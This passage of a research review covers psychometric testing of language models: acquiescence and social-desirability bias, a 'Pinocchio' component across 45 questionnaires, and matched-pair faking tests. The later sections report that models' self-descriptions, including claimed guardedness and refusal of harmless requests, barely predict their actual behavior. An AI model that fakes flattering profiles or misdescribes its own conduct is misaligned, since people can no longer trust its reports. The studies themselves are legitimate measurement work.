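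Meyer and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, which may be one reason their models stayed closer to the midpoint. Directional bias and the lean toward desirable answers may also change differently as models improve. Directional bias was smaller in the proprietary models, but *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites the earlier finding that the lean toward desirable answers was stronger in newer models.

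### One component across 45 questionnaires

If models differ in one general tendency, their scores on unrelated questionnaires should correlate. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Hubert Plisiecki and colleagues looked for this pattern in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires, on subjects from anxiety and mindfulness to religion and the work ethic. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, standardized the scores, and ran a principal component analysis on them.

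The first component explained 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores, and the second explained 12.0%. Plisiecki and colleagues named the first component the Pinocchio dimension. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with it at more than 0.5 in absolute value. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score on this dimension, −10.34, and Cohere's small Command-R7B had the highest, 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, far from GPT-5.4-Pro, so a model's developer doesn't determine its position.

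To interpret the component, they first tested whether an item's wording predicted how strongly its answers correlated with the component. Using numerical representations of word meaning, they found a weak relationship (*r* = 0.26). Items with words for bodily symptoms and distress, such as "dizziness" and "grief", tended to have higher correlations, and those with words about sponsorship and hospitality tended to have lower ones. They suspected that the component partly reflects how readily a model claims experiences for itself.

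Plisiecki and colleagues then had the models answer as a typical human would. If models disagree because some claim to have experiences and others don't, they should disagree less when answering for somebody else. Variance between models fell by about 61%, with some of the largest drops on items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. The researchers also averaged each model's original answers, giving more weight to items where variance had fallen more. This average correlated with the component at 0.864.

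Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, and 289 of the items could be matched to a correlation with the component. A regression of the transformed correlations on all six ratings gave a coefficient of +0.23 for inner-life content (95% interval 0.05 to 0.41) and −0.41 for social desirability (−0.65 to −0.16). The coefficients are in standard deviations, so an item rated one standard deviation more desirable had a transformed correlation 0.41 standard deviations lower. The other four coefficients were not distinguishable from zero. Together the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variation between items, which differs from the variation between models.

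High-scoring models therefore tend to agree with statements that describe inner experience or sound unflattering, and low-scoring models tend to reject them. Rejecting such a statement may be accurate as well as flattering. For example, when a system without a body denies feeling dizzy, its answer is both desirable and literally true.

### Could the component be acquiescence?

The analysis could not separate the component from acquiescence because no step used the items' keying. Plisiecki and colleagues took the weights for each questionnaire score from the models' own answers. If directional bias dominates those answers, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items get weights of the same sign, and the score mostly measures bias. A bias that correlated at 0.68 with each of the 45 scores would be enough to produce a component that explains 47% of their variance.

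The correlation of 0.864 also fits this explanation. The average used to calculate it combined raw answers to hundreds of items with only positive weights, so a model that chose high numbers everywhere would score high on it. The average probably also reflects a readiness to claim distress, since several of the questionnaires consist largely of symptoms and complaints. It would be an index of directional bias alone only if the items' content cancelled out.

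The ratings show that the component is more than acquiescence. A pure habit of agreeing would raise every item's correlation with the component by a similar amount, regardless of content, and the ratings would predict nothing. But a regression explains only how items differ from their average, so it can't show how much agreement contributes to that average.

Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire on sensitivity to punishment and reward. In its standard form, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the models saw those labels, high-scoring models chose low numbers on these items because they agreed with the statements. That would be evidence against a preference for high numbers, but it fits both a habit of agreeing and a readiness to claim human experiences.

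Plisiecki and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could settle much of this by computing each model's half-sum from the reverse-keyed questionnaires and correlating it with the component. The data include the Gavagai scale, a questionnaire made of nonsense. Because its items have no content, a strong correlation between raw agreement with them and the component would suggest that the component reflects response style.

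### Choosing between equally attractive statements

Okada and colleagues tried to remove the effect of desirability by asking respondents to choose between equally desirable statements. They began with 98 Big Five statements, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had each rated for desirability 30 times. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. An optimization program then chose 30 pairs of statements about different traits, with desirability ratings that differed by at most 0.18 points on the nine-point scale. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another is "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself".

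Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 50 personas with known Big Five profiles. They rated the 60 statements one at a time on a seven-point scale. They also compared the statements in pairs, where 1 meant the left statement described the persona much better and 7 meant the right one did. They completed both versions twice, once told to be honest and once told to make a really good impression.

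For single ratings, Okada and colleagues used the graded response model, which gives the probability of answering *r* or higher as

$$P(Y_{ij} \ge r) = F(a_j\theta_i - \kappa_{jr}).$$

θ is the trait that the statement measures, *a* is how strongly the statement reflects it (negative for reverse-keyed statements), κ is a threshold, and *F* is the logistic function. For pairs they used a Thurstonian model, in which each statement has an appeal μ = *a*θ and the answer depends on the difference in appeal:

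$$P(Y_{ip} \ge r) = F\!\left(\frac{\mu_{iR} - \mu_{iL}}{\sqrt2} - \kappa_{pr}\right).$$

A bias toward admirable statements adds *h*δ to each statement's appeal. The difference in appeal between the two statements therefore contains (*h*<sub>R</sub> − *h*<sub>L</sub>)δ, which is close to zero in a matched pair. A tendency to endorse everything also cancels. A preference for the right-hand statement does not cancel, and the model has no term for it, although Okada and colleagues randomized which statement appeared on which side.

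Their effect size is the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across personas. They reversed the sign for neuroticism so that positive values always mean a more desirable profile. Nine models and five traits give 45 comparisons. After correction for multiple tests, all 45 shifts were significant at the 1% level with single ratings, and four were with matched pairs. With 50 personas, significance at that level requires an effect of at least about 0.56.

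The other 41 shifts may not be zero, since an effect of nearly 0.5 would have missed significance. Averaged over traits, most models' effects were above 0.5 with single ratings and typically below 0.5 with pairs. Part of this drop may come from noise, because the paired version collects 30 answers instead of 60, and noisier scores vary more between the two instructions. If noise doubled the variance of the changes, the effect size would fall by 29% even if faking stayed the same. But the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also moved much less with pairs, so noise can't explain the whole drop.

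A more basic limitation is that, because of the matching, the format can measure almost nothing about general goodness, whether real or faked. In all 30 pairs, the two statements describe either the desirable ends of their traits or the undesirable ends, if low neuroticism counts as desirable. If a respondent becomes more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted, open and calm by the same amount, and the statements reflect their traits equally strongly, both statements in each pair fit the respondent better or worse by the same amount, so no answer changes.

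When models were instructed to answer honestly, single ratings often recovered the personas' assigned profiles better than pairs did, though most models still reached a correlation of at least 0.50 using pairs. Much of this gap may arise because pairs don't measure general goodness. Based on the correlations that Okada and colleagues used to generate the personas, general goodness accounts for about 45% of the variance in the profiles. Without it, even noise-free answers would have a correlation of only about 0.74 with each assigned trait.

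Researchers can still use matched pairs to test whether a model describes itself as more conscientious than agreeable. But when an assistant looks good on all five traits, they have to observe its behavior to find out whether the scores are accurate.

### Self-description and behavior

Nobody appears to have tested half-difference scores against behavior. Contreras came close, with a questionnaire that doesn't depend on human traits. He wrote 240 rating items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, with about half of them reverse-keyed. (Another 60 items described scenarios.) The 25 models answered each item 30 times, and factor analysis of the rating items produced five factors:

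- responsiveness, or adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference, or keeping to instructions and withholding judgment
- guardedness, or caution and refusal
- boldness, or originality and confidence
- verbosity, or adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help

These scales are excellent by the usual standards. Alpha was at least 0.93 for all five, and the factors reappeared in a separate half of the runs. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to 20 ordinary user requests. Three language-model judges rated all of the responses on the same five qualities, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

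| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judges' ratings | Human and judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions were only weakly related to either set of ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 and left those for the other four traits between −0.18 and 0.26. Even self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (*r* = 0.12).

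With 25 models, the interval around any single correlation is wide. For guardedness, it runs from −0.49 to 0.16. The average correlation is more precise, and the upper limit of its interval is 0.18.

Directional bias alone could produce such low correlations if few items were reversed. Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may have inflated the internal consistency of his scales. He also set each item's final scoring direction by its loading, so a high alpha can't rule out bias. But the gap between reversed and non-reversed items was at most 0.22 points, which implies an average shift of no more than 0.11, although opposite biases in different models could partly cancel out in that average. Verbosity, one of the two factors with few reversed items, also predicted behavior best. If bias were the main reason for the low correlations, Verbosity should have been among the worst predictors.

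Responsiveness looks more like a case of desirability. It draws on 11 of the 12 kinds of behavior covered by Contreras's items, and he describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor. Models whose answers scored higher on it got higher ratings from the language-model judges, but hardly any higher from people. The difference between the two correlations was significant (*p* = 0.04) without correction for multiple tests, and controlling for length and formatting did not remove the link with the judges' ratings. This may be because the models and their judges learned the same idea of what a good assistant sounds like. A researcher who validated the questionnaire using only language models would have concluded that this scale worked.

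### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

Desirability should matter most where one answer is plainly unacceptable. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and paired each test with a practical task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods to otherwise identical Black and white users. For moral values, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

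The tests correlated as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, respect for authority with benevolent sexism at 0.43, and concern for fairness with hostile sexism at −0.37. Jung and colleagues take this as evidence that the tests reflect the expected relationships. With 17 models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. A tendency to give acceptable answers would also produce the correlations of sexism with racism and of fairness with hostile sexism, because it lowers both sexism and racism scores and raises fairness scores. A general tendency to agree would push the correlation between fairness and hostile sexism in the positive direction.

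The test scores did not predict behavior. Their correlations with the practical tasks were weakly positive or negative, and negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored low on sexism but wrote letters that praised a woman's "warm and generous spirit". Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test but show more bias in their housing recommendations.

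Noise and an independent directional bias can only pull a correlation toward zero, so they can't explain a negative one. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. A model that rejects such a statement is responding to its content, so the half-difference would count the rejection as low sexism. The tasks are also imperfect criteria, because each construct had only one and a count of stereotyped words captures only part of sexism. The negative correlations might not hold for other tasks.

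### Dispositions that questionnaires miss

Models may have stable dispositions even if their questionnaire scores are poor. In Contreras's data, people and judges who rated the same 300 responses agreed on the models' guardedness at 0.78, which they could not have done unless the models differed visibly in how cautious they are. The word ratings Kriegmair and Wulff collected also point to stable differences. Questionnaires written for people could miss these differences, and Meyer and colleagues call for assessments designed for language models.

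New items alone may not close the gap between self-report and behavior. Contreras wrote items for language models, and most of the gap remained, so traits borrowed from humans can't be the whole problem. But he chose the behaviors himself, and other items might do better. Format also matters, since his scenario and rating items ranked the models in unrelated orders (average *r* = −0.07) even though they covered the same kinds of behavior.

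Okada and colleagues' personas show that models can report a profile through a questionnaire when the prompt contains that profile. A model's default caution may not be described anywhere it can access. It may answer questions about itself using descriptions of assistants from its training data and its developers, and the resulting self-description could be stable and coherent but wrong.

Jung and colleagues recommend tests that resemble real tasks, and Contreras recommends basing claims about a model's caution or helpfulness on ratings of its behavior. Raters have response styles too, so Contreras gave each rater, human or model, a randomly chosen forward or reverse wording of every statement to average out any habit of agreeing. This did not remove biases that depend on content. Model raters' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a response, compared with 0.44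 for human raters.
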